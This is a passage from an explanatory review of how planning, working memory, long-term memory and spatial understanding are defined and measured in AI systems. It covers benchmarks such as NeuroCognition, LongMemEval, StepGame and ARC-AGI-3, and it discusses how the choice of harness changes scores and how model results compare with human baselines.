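Planning tests need problems whose solutions a computer can check. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A language model can list its moves for a program to replay. The program rejects any illegal move, checks whether the full stack has reached the target peg, and compares the number of moves with the minimum, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* discs (seven moves for three discs, 127 for seven). A program can also check travel plans by comparing each flight and date with the stated constraints.

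A correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't prove that a model planned. Burnell and colleagues describe planning as building a tree of possible actions and pruning the bad branches, but a model can apply the general method found in many textbooks without considering any alternatives. Irregular starting positions or altered rules make that method harder to apply, and a search program can still find the shortest solution.

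Planning gets less attention than card sorting in the newer batteries. Hou's 13 tests include no planning problem, and neither do the three chosen by Haznitrama and colleagues. Momentè and colleagues did use a planning dataset, with eight open models. Planning scores correlated more strongly with results on question-and-answer benchmarks than with results on interactive word games, while working memory scores correlated more strongly with the games. The planning result is surprising because the games included Wordle, where planning would seem to help. But eight models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Momentè and colleagues themselves call the analysis speculative.

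Goal maintenance is harder to isolate, because a model that drops a goal may have forgotten it, misunderstood it or given something else priority. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) comes close to a direct test. Three models received a problem to solve along with a formatting instruction, such as to end with a particular phrase. Across more than 8,000 prompts, adding the problem reduced compliance with the formatting instruction by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the answer and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. The paper classes these failures as prospective memory, so a taxonomy that listed both goal maintenance and prospective memory could count the same failure under either.

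### The NeuroCognition benchmark

Haznitrama and colleagues published their benchmark, NeuroCognition, in March 2026. Their factor analysis of 156 models had found one general factor behind scores on ten standard benchmarks, and they wanted narrower tests. They chose a card-sorting test, a spatial working memory test and Raven's matrices. Raven's matrices are pattern puzzles that measure abstract reasoning more than executive function. They ran each test on ten models, in both text and image form.

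In the spatial working memory test, tokens are hidden in a set of boxes and the player opens one box at a time. Once found, a token reappears in a box that has not yet held it. The harder version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, for a total of 24 tokens to find. Players lose marks for reopening a box they know to be empty, for opening one that has already yielded all its tokens, and for naming a box that doesn't exist. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of valid guesses without these errors. A player who found 20 of the 24 tokens and made 10 errors in 100 guesses would score 20/24 × 0.9 = 0.75.

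Eleven young adults took both tests twice, once from memory and once while able to see a full record of their earlier moves. The table shows scores on the harder versions for these people and six of the ten models.

| | Spatial memory, text | Spatial memory, images | Card sorting, text | Card sorting, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from memory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People, with a record of moves | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
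| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | below 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | below 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

All of these models have newer successors, so the scores reflect what AI could do in early 2026, not what it can do now. The leading models already sorted cards about as well as people did, and much better than the open models of a year earlier. GPT-5 made no perseverative choices on the hard version, in text or in images. The newer models could also reason before each answer, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as better models did.

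A model that did well on one test could do poorly on another. Qwen3-VL-235B was among the worst at card sorting but the best at Raven's matrices in image form, where it solved 49%, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study. Scores could also vary widely between identical runs. On the easier image version of the spatial test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

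It is less clear that the card-sorting score measures flexibility in general. If it does, it should predict how well a model handles other kinds of switching. Haznitrama and colleagues compared it with a test in which the conversation changes abruptly from one task to another. The correlation was only 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. They suggest that the conversation test is less demanding because it involves a single switch.

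### Flexibility in agents that use tools

A more practical version of card sorting replaces the cards with software tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models three groups of tools for finding meeting times. All three groups did the same job, but only one worked at a time. The test switched which group worked without notice during a session of up to 90 turns, and the models could detect the switch only from a bare failure message. The models ran inside a harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, stored state and instructions.

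When the working group switched to one that had never worked before, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, 39%. GPT-5.5 did this by calling several groups at once, and only a quarter of its calls went to the one that worked. The weaker models more often settled on a routine that left out the working group.

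Ye also calculates a set-shifting score by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. A model that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. When Ye added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models hardly improved.

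GPT-5.5 was therefore able to shift all along, and its low score reflected a propensity to hedge rather than a missing capability. Hedging is sensible when tools may fail without notice. Ye uses the word "perseveration" only if the model had settled on the old group before the change, since a model that never settled may still be exploring.

### Does rereading make it a different task?

The most serious objection to the working memory results is that a model can usually reread what a person has to remember. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* reports that as small models learned the n-back task from scratch, their attention (the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the input counts) became concentrated on the position *n* steps back. A model that works this way is looking up the answer. Hou and colleagues accept this objection and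 say that their digit span results are not estimates of capacity. On nine-digit lists in forward order, their models were 75% accurate and people were 33% accurate, as one would expect if the models could reread the list.

Haznitrama and colleagues reply that working memory requires both maintenance, which is holding on to information, and manipulation, which is updating it and using it towards a goal. Leaving the history in view removes the need for maintenance but not for manipulation, so they gave people the same record of moves that the models had. With the record, people's average score across all versions of the spatial test rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Forgetting therefore accounted for most of their errors, and the fair comparison for a model is the higher score.

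The digit span results support this reply, because reversing the digits was not trivial even though the models could reread them. The models Hou tested correctly reversed lists of three digits 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

The best models' results don't fit Haznitrama and colleagues' conclusion that people struggle to remember while models struggle to manipulate. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on the hard text version, which requires just as much updating as the image version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with only pictures and 0.99 when text accompanied them. Misreading the pictures explains the lower score at least as well as poor manipulation does. The conclusion fits weaker models better. For example, o4-mini scored 0.81 on the text version, while people with a record of their moves scored 0.97.

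The objection is weaker for card sorting, because the current rule never appears in the history and the player has to infer it from feedback. A record of past moves raised people's scores by 0.06 on card sorting and 0.08 on the spatial test, but with only 11 people that difference means little. Ye's agents are better evidence, because some of them kept calling tools that no longer worked even though they had every earlier failure message in view.

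A "working memory" score from a text test is best read as a measure of how well a system updates and uses information that is still available to it. Measuring what the system retains requires a test that removes the information first.

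## How is memory defined and tested in AI systems?

Memory is the ability to store information and retrieve it later. Working memory serves the task of the moment, but a person may go days or years before using other memories again. Prunty and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both list the same four kinds, which come from psychology:

- **Semantic memory** is memory for facts that aren't tied to any occasion, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.
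- **Episodic memory** is memory for particular events, such as missing the last train home from Paris in March.
- **Procedural memory** is memory for how to do something, such as riding a bicycle.
- **Prospective memory** is remembering to carry out a plan at the right moment, such as buying milk when you pass the shop.

Burnell and colleagues define episodic memory to include the sights and sounds of an event, the order in which things happened and where objects were. A text-only test therefore covers only part of episodic memory as they define it.

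### Evidence from people

The psychologist Endel Tulving separated episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 chapter, *Episodic and Semantic Memory*. People usually recall an event together with its time and place, but they can know a fact without knowing when they learned it. The distinction was then more a proposal than a finding. Some of the best evidence came later from K.C., a patient Tulving studied. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. kept much of his general knowledge but could not recall a single event from his own life.

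In *Preserved Learning and Retention of Pattern-Analyzing Skill in Amnesia*, Cohen and Squire (1980) taught people with amnesia to read words in mirror writing. The patients improved as quickly as a comparison group and still had the skill three months later, although they remembered little of the words they had read and often didn't remember the practice sessions at all. This suggests that learning the skill and remembering the sessions relied on more than one memory system.

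This experiment separates procedural memory from the other kinds, but it doesn't separate memory of facts from memory of events. The psychologist Larry Squire's later classification, which *Echo* (2025) uses for language models, reflects this by grouping semantic and episodic memory as "declarative" memory and putting skills in a separate category.

Prospective memory has no place of its own in that classification, because psychologists define it by what people use it for. Someone who comes home without milk may have forgotten the plan to buy it, which is an ordinary lapse of memory. Or they may remember the plan as soon as someone asks, which means they kept the information but didn't recall it at the shop.

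### Where an AI system keeps information

A language model can draw on information in its weights and its context window. The weights are the numerical settings that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The context window is the text the model can process at one time, including the user's messages and some of the model's own earlier output. A harness can add an external store, such as a folder of files or a database, and copy records from it into the context window.

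An AI system's weights, context window and external store correspond only roughly to human memory for facts, recent events and older events. The weights contain facts, but also skills, such as how to write a computer program, and information about events, such as famous battles. The context window contains facts and instructions as well as a record of what has happened. It also keeps an exact copy of the text, whereas *Echo* points out that psychologists think people reconstruct an event each time they recall it.

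An external store can combine all of these. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games and writes files for its own later use, without changing the model's weights. The files contain rules it has confirmed, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can run again, which in human terms are facts, lessons from past attempts and skills.

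Prospective memory fits worst. A plan in a file is only text until something prompts the model to act on it. A language model runs only when the harness calls it, so it can't act on a three o'clock appointment at the right time unless the harness includes a timer.

Burnell and colleagues define memory without reference to where a system stores information. They regard "short-term" and "long-term" memory as names for mechanisms in the human brain that may have no counterpart in a machine. They would instead measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

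### Learning, remembering and forgetting

Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties. Learning is acquiring new knowledge or skills, and memory is keeping them over time. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem. If it takes in the correction and later loses it, it has a memory problem. They admit the two may be hard to tell apart in practice.

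Testing a system soon after it reads new material and again later helps distinguish failure to learn from forgetting. Suppose a system reads 20 new facts and can answer questions about 18 of them immediately, but only nine a week later. It failed to learn two facts and forgot nine. A single test at the end of the week would have shown 11 failures without showing which facts it had never learned and which it had forgotten.

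For a machine, though, the number of days may matter less than the amount of new material, or the number of separate sessions, since the system learned something. Time alone doesn't change a file, but a context window fills up as material is added, and some harnesses then delete the oldest text.

Burnell and colleagues also list forgetting as an ability. They mean removing outdated, wrong or irrelevant information, which makes the rest easier to store and find. If a customer moves from Leeds to Cardiff, an assistant that still has both addresses may send a parcel to Leeds. Deleting the old address would prevent this. Attaching a date to each address would too, and the assistant could still say where the customer used to live. A test that asks only for the current address can't show whether the assistant deleted the old one or dated both.

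### Tests of facts and events

The usual test of semantic memory is a closed-book quiz, in which the model answers factual questions without searching the internet or reading documents. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas et al., 2025) is one such quiz, with 1,000 short questions. Its score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with its accuracy on those it attempts, so it penalises both guessing and excessive caution. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100, but newer models have since replaced it. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but couldn't retrieve it.

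Tests of episodic memory measure whether a model can recall who did what, where and when. *LMEB* (2026), a collection of 22 memory datasets, includes EPBench, which uses invented events so that a model can't know them from training. Each event has a time, a place, people and a description. For example, a long text might say that Lena mended a bicycle at the harbour on 3 May, and also describe other events involving Lena, the harbour or that date. A question might ask for everything Lena did at the harbour, or the last place she visited. Huet and colleagues (2025), who created EPBench, found that leading models of the time struggled when several events were related, even in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

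Other tests use conversations. *REMem* (2026) uses synthetic conversations from LoCoMo and real ones from REALTALK. Both collections include questions about when things happened and about other details. LoCoMo spreads each conversation over as many as 35 sessions, but the average conversation is only about 9,000 tokens long. Current models can read all of that at once, so a high score may show only that they can look up an event in the text.

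The same caution applies to the episodic memory scores in Prunty and colleagues' profiles. About half of the items in their battery require some episodic memory, but the battery consists of existing benchmark questions, not tests spread over several sessions. An employer therefore couldn't tell from a good score whether an assistant will remember last week's meeting.

### Tests across sessions

To test retention across sessions, an evaluator gives a system information in one conversation, ends it, and asks about it in a later one. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a long history of conversations and has 500 questions. Some require the system to combine details from several sessions. Others require it to use the newer of two conflicting facts or to say that the user never mentioned something. The accuracy of chat assistants and language models fell by about 30% when they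 had to remember information over a long series of sessions.

Such histories fit more easily into larger context windows, so newer tests use longer histories. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) includes conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Even models with million-token context windows did worse as the conversations grew, with or without a search tool.

When a history is too long for the context window, the result of a memory test depends heavily on the program that searches the external store. A system can fail because the search returned the wrong record, even if the language model would have answered correctly with the right one. *LMEB* tests the search program separately, by supplying a question and a set of records and checking whether the program finds the relevant ones. One of its datasets uses autobiographies rearranged into a dated sequence that allows for flashbacks.

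### Tests of skills and intentions

An evaluator could adapt Cohen and Squire's experiment to test procedural memory in AI. The evaluator would let a system practise an unfamiliar task, remove the record of the practice, and then measure whether the system does better on new examples than an identical one that never practised. A language model with fixed weights and no external store must fail, because practice does not change it. A system that saves scripts might pass, but its skill would be stored in its files.

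Psychologists test prospective memory by giving people an instruction to carry out during other work, such as pressing a key whenever a certain word appears. The same design suits a language model. The evaluator might ask it to add a warning the next time a supplier's name comes up, give it an hour of unrelated documents, and then mention the supplier. If the model fails to add the warning, the evaluator should ask it what the instruction was. If it can repeat the instruction, the information was available but the cue didn't trigger the action.

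*Did You Forget What I Asked?*, the formatting experiment described earlier, comes close to this, but it put the formatting instruction and the problem in the same prompt, so the models never had to keep the intention for long. This kind of memory also seems hard to recognise in ordinary test questions, since the two AI raters that Prunty and colleagues used did not agree on which items required it.

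### How a harness changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example of how much stored information can affect a score, although it was not designed as a memory benchmark. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people need. A player who discovers on move 10 that a switch opens a door has to use that discovery many moves later.

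In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every action. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and its own brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn.

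OpenAI then ran the games with a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize later began publishing results from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter". The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

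ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores for a newer OpenAI model. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

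The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held constant, the adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

Reasoning effort affected results greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, probably because a model with access to its earlier conclusions needs little new thinking on each turn. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol think less before each action for this reason. More reasoning didn't always help in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra did better with none than with a little.

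The harness can also change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably also with an adapter, which would put it 2.3 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

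Comparisons over time are just as easy to get wrong. The same *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at nearly 100% in September, but the July score comes from ARC Prize's own harness and the September score from an adapter. When both models use ARC Prize's harness, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Does the model remember, or the whole system?

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in crediting the harness with the 99.9% score. The adapter supplied no information about the games. It preserved only GPT-6 Astra's own work, and a model that couldn't work out the rules would have had nothing useful to preserve. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could still write notes, and it invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. Its lower score there partly reflects how well it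 chose what to write down.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same conditions, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products make that reasoning available. Both arguments are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Someone choosing a product needs to know how it performs with its normal memory features, while a researcher who wants to know why one model does better than another needs to hold those features constant.

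Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts of a system work, and the parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor measure of the product that people use. Human brains have specialised parts too, and psychologists usually test the whole person. The drawback is that the same model would seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

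Some tools would defeat the purpose of a memory test. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a quiz on historical events. If the system can search the internet, the quiz measures its ability to search, not its semantic memory. Searching the system's own notes seems different. It resembles a case in *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, partly because he always has it with him, trusts it, and put the information there himself.

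By that standard, the reasoning that an adapter preserves and the files that Frieder's agent writes have a good claim to be part of the system's memory, while a stranger's web page does not. The standard leaves much room for dispute. For example, a database that the user's employer filled in advance is always available and trusted, but the system did not acquire its contents through experience.

Evaluators can learn more by changing the stored notes while keeping the model the same. They could run the model with its own notes, with no notes, and with notes that another model wrote about the same task. If it does much better with the other model's notes than with its own, its weakness is in what it records. If good notes don't help, its weakness is in finding or using them.

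Comparisons with people also depend on the tools each side can use. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools as the AI system. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting guards' movements. The roughly 500 people who provided the human baseline had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

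## How are spatial and object understanding defined and tested in AI systems?

Spatial and object understanding is the ability to work out where things are, how they behave and what they could be used for. It covers at least four abilities, and someone fetching a ladder from a shed uses all of them. They use spatial reasoning (working out sizes, distances, directions and positions) to judge whether the ladder will fit through the door, and navigation to find a way round the flower beds. They use object permanence to know that the ladder is still there behind the closed door, and functional perception to notice that a brick could hold the door open.

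Prunty and colleagues list spatial reasoning and navigation as a single capability, which they later merged with planning. They also extend functional perception beyond objects to the roles that people and information can play in reaching a goal. Although knowing which colleague to ask for a password has little to do with vision, it counts as functional perception under this definition.

### Origins in research on infants and animals

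The psychologist Jean Piaget found that babies younger than about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and concluded that they lack object permanence. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman measured how long babies looked instead of whether they reached. They reported that five-month-olds looked longer at a screen that seemed to swing through a solid box behind it than at one that stopped at the box. The babies apparently expected the hidden box to still be there. Piaget's babies may therefore have failed because they couldn't plan a search. An AI system can also fail a test that requires it to act because it can't plan the action, even if it has object permanence.

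In *Core Knowledge* (2007), Spelke and Katherine Kinzler argue that human thought rests on a few systems that appear early in infancy and that other animals share. One deals with objects and another with the layout of the surroundings. Infants expect an object to hold together as it moves, to follow an unbroken path, and to affect other objects only by touching them. Object permanence follows from expecting an unbroken path, because a ball that rolls behind a screen must still be somewhere. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Chiandetti and Vallortigara report something similar in newly hatched chicks. When looking for a hidden object, the chicks went to the screen big enough to conceal it, although they had never seen one thing hide another.

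In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman described rats that had learned a roundabout route to food. When he blocked that route, many chose a new path that pointed towards the food, which suggests they had learned the layout and not just a series of turns. A good navigation test therefore includes a blocked route or a possible shortcut, so that a system can't pass by repeating a list of directions.

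The idea of functional perception goes back to the psychologist James Gibson, who used "affordances" to mean what the surroundings offer an animal. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), an affordance depends on the animal as well as the object. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but an obstacle for a toddler. Most questions for language models assume a human body, so they test knowledge of what people can do with an object. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has to identify what its own gripper can do with the object.

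### Text puzzles

Written questions are the cheapest way to test all four abilities. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of functional perception from the PIQA benchmark. The question is how to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are blowing into a bin bag or a tin can. An object permanence question might describe someone who puts a key in a box and carries the box to the kitchen, and the system would then have to say where the key is.

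*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) tests spatial reasoning with puzzles generated by a program. The program links lettered objects in a chain, gives each link one of eight directions, turns each link into a sentence based on wording from crowdworkers, and shuffles the sentences. The AI system must then work out where one object is in relation to another, which can take up to ten steps. Some puzzles include distracting facts.

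The following item, slightly reworded, comes from Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*:

1. Q is directly to the right of O.
2. Q is to the upper left of M.
3. X is above E.
4. O is to the upper right of E.
5. W is to the lower right of M.

A system can answer the question "Where is W in relation to E?" by placing E at the centre of a grid, treating each direction as a move of one square, and following the chain from E to W.

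| Step | Fact used | Move | Position (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | E is at (0, 0) |
| 1 | 4 | One right, one up | O is at (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | One right | Q is at (2, 1) |
| 3 | 2 | One right, one down | M is at (3, 0) |
| 4 | 5 | One right, one down | W is at (4, −1) |

W is four squares to the right of E and one square below it, so the answer is "lower right", and Fact 3 is not needed to work it out.

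None of the facts gives a distance, so this answer depends on a convention. If O were two squares above E instead of one, W would be level with E and the answer would be "right". *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) lists these fixed angles and distances among StepGame's limitations, and also that every puzzle has exactly one solution. An ordinary description of a room usually fits several arrangements.

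Li and colleagues also found that 14 of StepGame's 214 sentence templates were wrong. Some reversed a direction, so the official answer contradicted the story. Faulty sentences appeared in about 8% of the shortest puzzles and 54% of the longest. Prunty and colleagues took 1,563 items in their battery from StepGame and cite the original version. If their copy still contains the faulty templates, some systems lost marks for answers that matched the story.

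On a corrected version of the test, GPT-4, a leading model of the time, solved all the one-step puzzles but only 25% of the ten-step ones. Its ten-step score rose to 65% when the prompt had it write down coordinates as it went, and to 95% when it also laid out the chain of objects first. Li and colleagues used only 20 puzzles of each length, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, GPT-4 could evidently handle single directions but often failed on long chains, and that failure is as much a weakness in working memory or planning as in spatial reasoning.

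### Image tests and visual deficits

A system given a picture has to extract the spatial facts itself. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, are uneven at this. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Tangtartharakul and Storrs gave 51 visual tests to three leading models of late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tests came from established batteries, several of which clinicians use with patients, and the other 22 came from experimental psychology.

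Clinicians consider a patient impaired on a test if they score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were impaired on 18 of the 50 tests that had suitable human data, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16.

The models mostly failed at things people find trivial. They recognised objects slightly better than people did, even from outlines and silhouettes, but had trouble comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar shapes. They named separate letters and shapes as well as people did, but did much worse when these overlapped. A model that can't make sense of one object partly covering another may therefore fail an image test of object permanence even if it knows that hidden things still exist.

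In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs calls this pattern "incredibly rare" in people. AI models may show it because captions on the internet name objects but seldom describe the position or length of lines. Another possible reason, which Tangtartharakul and Storrs take from research on open models, is that the part of a model that processes images captures these details, but the part that writes the answer uses them poorly. The test format may also have exaggerated the contrast, because most of the questions that asked for a name were about recognising objects.

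Some of these weaknesses persisted in later models. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions that require combining evidence from distant parts of an image, for example by following a continuous line. The models scored barely above chance on two versions of the questions that are trivial for people.

### Seeing from another person's position

Children learn to judge whether another person can see something before they can judge how it looks to that person. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the six researchers also worked on the capability profiles.

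The first task shows a room from above, with a person who may face any direction and a symbol on the floor that looks different from the other side, such as a 6 that becomes a 9. The questions ask whether the person can see the symbol, what it looks like to them, and whether it is on their left or right. The hardest questions involve two symbols and ask, for example, which one the person sees on their right.

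GPT-4o answered 75% of the hardest questions correctly when the person's direction was within 45 degrees of the viewer's, but only 2% when the two were nearly opposite. The accuracy of o3, which reasons before it answers, fell from 77% to 31%. On easier questions about how a symbol looks, the two reasoning models did best when the directions were the same or opposite, and worst in between. People remain accurate at every angle but take longer as the angle grows. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models used a shortcut, such as swapping left and right whenever the person faces the viewer, which works at 180 degrees but not at 100.

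The second task, the Director Task, is closer to everyday cooperation. A director stands behind a set of shelves and asks for an item, but some compartments have solid backs that hide their contents from the director. If the director asks for "the topmost star", the right choice is the topmost star that the director can see. On requests of this kind, o3 was right 97% of the time when no hidden item matched the description and 37% when one did. Having to reverse left and right reduced o3's accuracy only from 85% to 77% but o4-mini's from 76% to 11%, so the same request can be hard for two models for different reasons.

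### Scores on newer spatial benchmarks

Four benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test newer models. *PolyComp* (2026) contains questions about three-dimensional shapes made of cubes. *StateSight* (2026) has three tasks in which a model must reconstruct an arrangement that the picture does not show directly. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether a model can use spatial clues to locate a target on a computer screen. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes 500 questions about positions, distances and movement in 20 recorded scenes.

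| Benchmark | Model scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *PolyComp* | GPT-5.6 Sol 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 39.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 27.5% | Guessing: 25% |
| *StateSight*, tasks 1, 2 and 3 | GPT-5.5 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3%; Claude Sonnet 5 53.3%, 18.7% and 7.3% | People's scores fell much less from task to task |
| *GUI-Primitives* | Claude Opus 4.7 32.4% | People: 96.9% |
| *Ropedia Xperience 2* | Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, GPT-5 65.8% | None |

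*GUI-Primitives* probably overstates the gap between people and models, because they were tested differently. The models had to give the coordinates of a point inside the target, so a model that identified the right button but misjudged its position got no credit.

On *Ropedia Xperience 2*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 12 more of the 500 questions correctly than the much newer GPT-6 Astra, which is too small a lead to show that the older model is better. The overall score also doesn't show how much accuracy varies by type of question. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the questions about height right but only 27% of those about distance.

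Asking models to write out their steps did not reliably help on *StateSight*. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on the third task, at 30.0%, but GPT-5.5 scored lower on all three. The contrast with StepGame would make sense if the errors begin when models misread the image, since reasoning carefully from the wrong facts doesn't correct them. StepGame gives the facts in words, so the model only has to combine them.

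### Acting in a simulated world

Animal-AI tests whether a player can apply spatial reasoning, navigation and functional perception in a simulated arena, not just describe them. The arena is based on laboratory experiments with animals. The player controls a ball-shaped agent that must collect food, shown as green and yellow balls, and avoid hazards. The standard set has 900 tasks in ten levels. Level 1 only requires reaching the food, level 3 adds obstacles such as walls and ramps, level 8 tests object permanence, and level 10 requires using objects as tools.

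Mecattaf and colleagues connected the arena to the same three model families that Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested. A model received one picture at a time and replied with commands to turn a number of degrees or move a distance. Each model attempted each of 40 tasks three times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 59 children aged six to ten who had played the same tasks. The models completed some tasks in levels 1 and 2 but rarely succeeded at higher levels. The children did clearly better overall.

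Clumsy controls may explain much of the difference. The models received no visual input while a command was running, so one that turned 180 degrees could turn past the food without detecting it. They often lined up with a ball and narrowly missed. They could also give at most 30 sets of commands per task, while the children steered continuously and could learn from one task to the next. Because the models also struggled with obstacles in plain view, their failures in level 8 are weak evidence that they lacked object permanence.

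### Controls for language, sight and movement

Each kind of test can misrepresent a system's spatial understanding in a different way. A system can pass a text puzzle without understanding space, fail an image test because it processes images poorly, or fail in a simulated world because it can't control its movement.

A program can pass a text-based test of spatial reasoning without being able to solve other spatial problems, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door. Li and colleagues wrote one that solves StepGame without a language model. It matched each sentence to its template, replaced it with a pair of numbers and added up the pairs. It scored 100% on the corrected puzzles at every length.

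A system that calculates with symbols isn't necessarily cheating, since people use coordinates too. The program is limited to sentences that match its templates. Evaluators can check whether a language model has the same limitation by rewording the puzzle, stating unequal distances, or asking for a shortcut that no sentence mentions. A model that still answers correctly has a more useful grasp of the layout than the program does, whatever form that grasp takes.

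The simplest control for an image test is to remove the image. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) points out that models can infer many answers from the question and answer options alone. For example, anyone can guess that a ceiling lamp is higher than a table. If a model scores well without the image, the test measures general knowledge.

As a second control, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues asked the models only what was in the picture, namely the symbol on the floor and the direction the person was facing. The models named symbols well but had trouble with direction, despite an added arrow showing it. Most did much better once the researchers left out cases where the person faced a corner, but GPT-4o-mini did not. Its failures to take the person's perspective may therefore have begun with misreading the picture.

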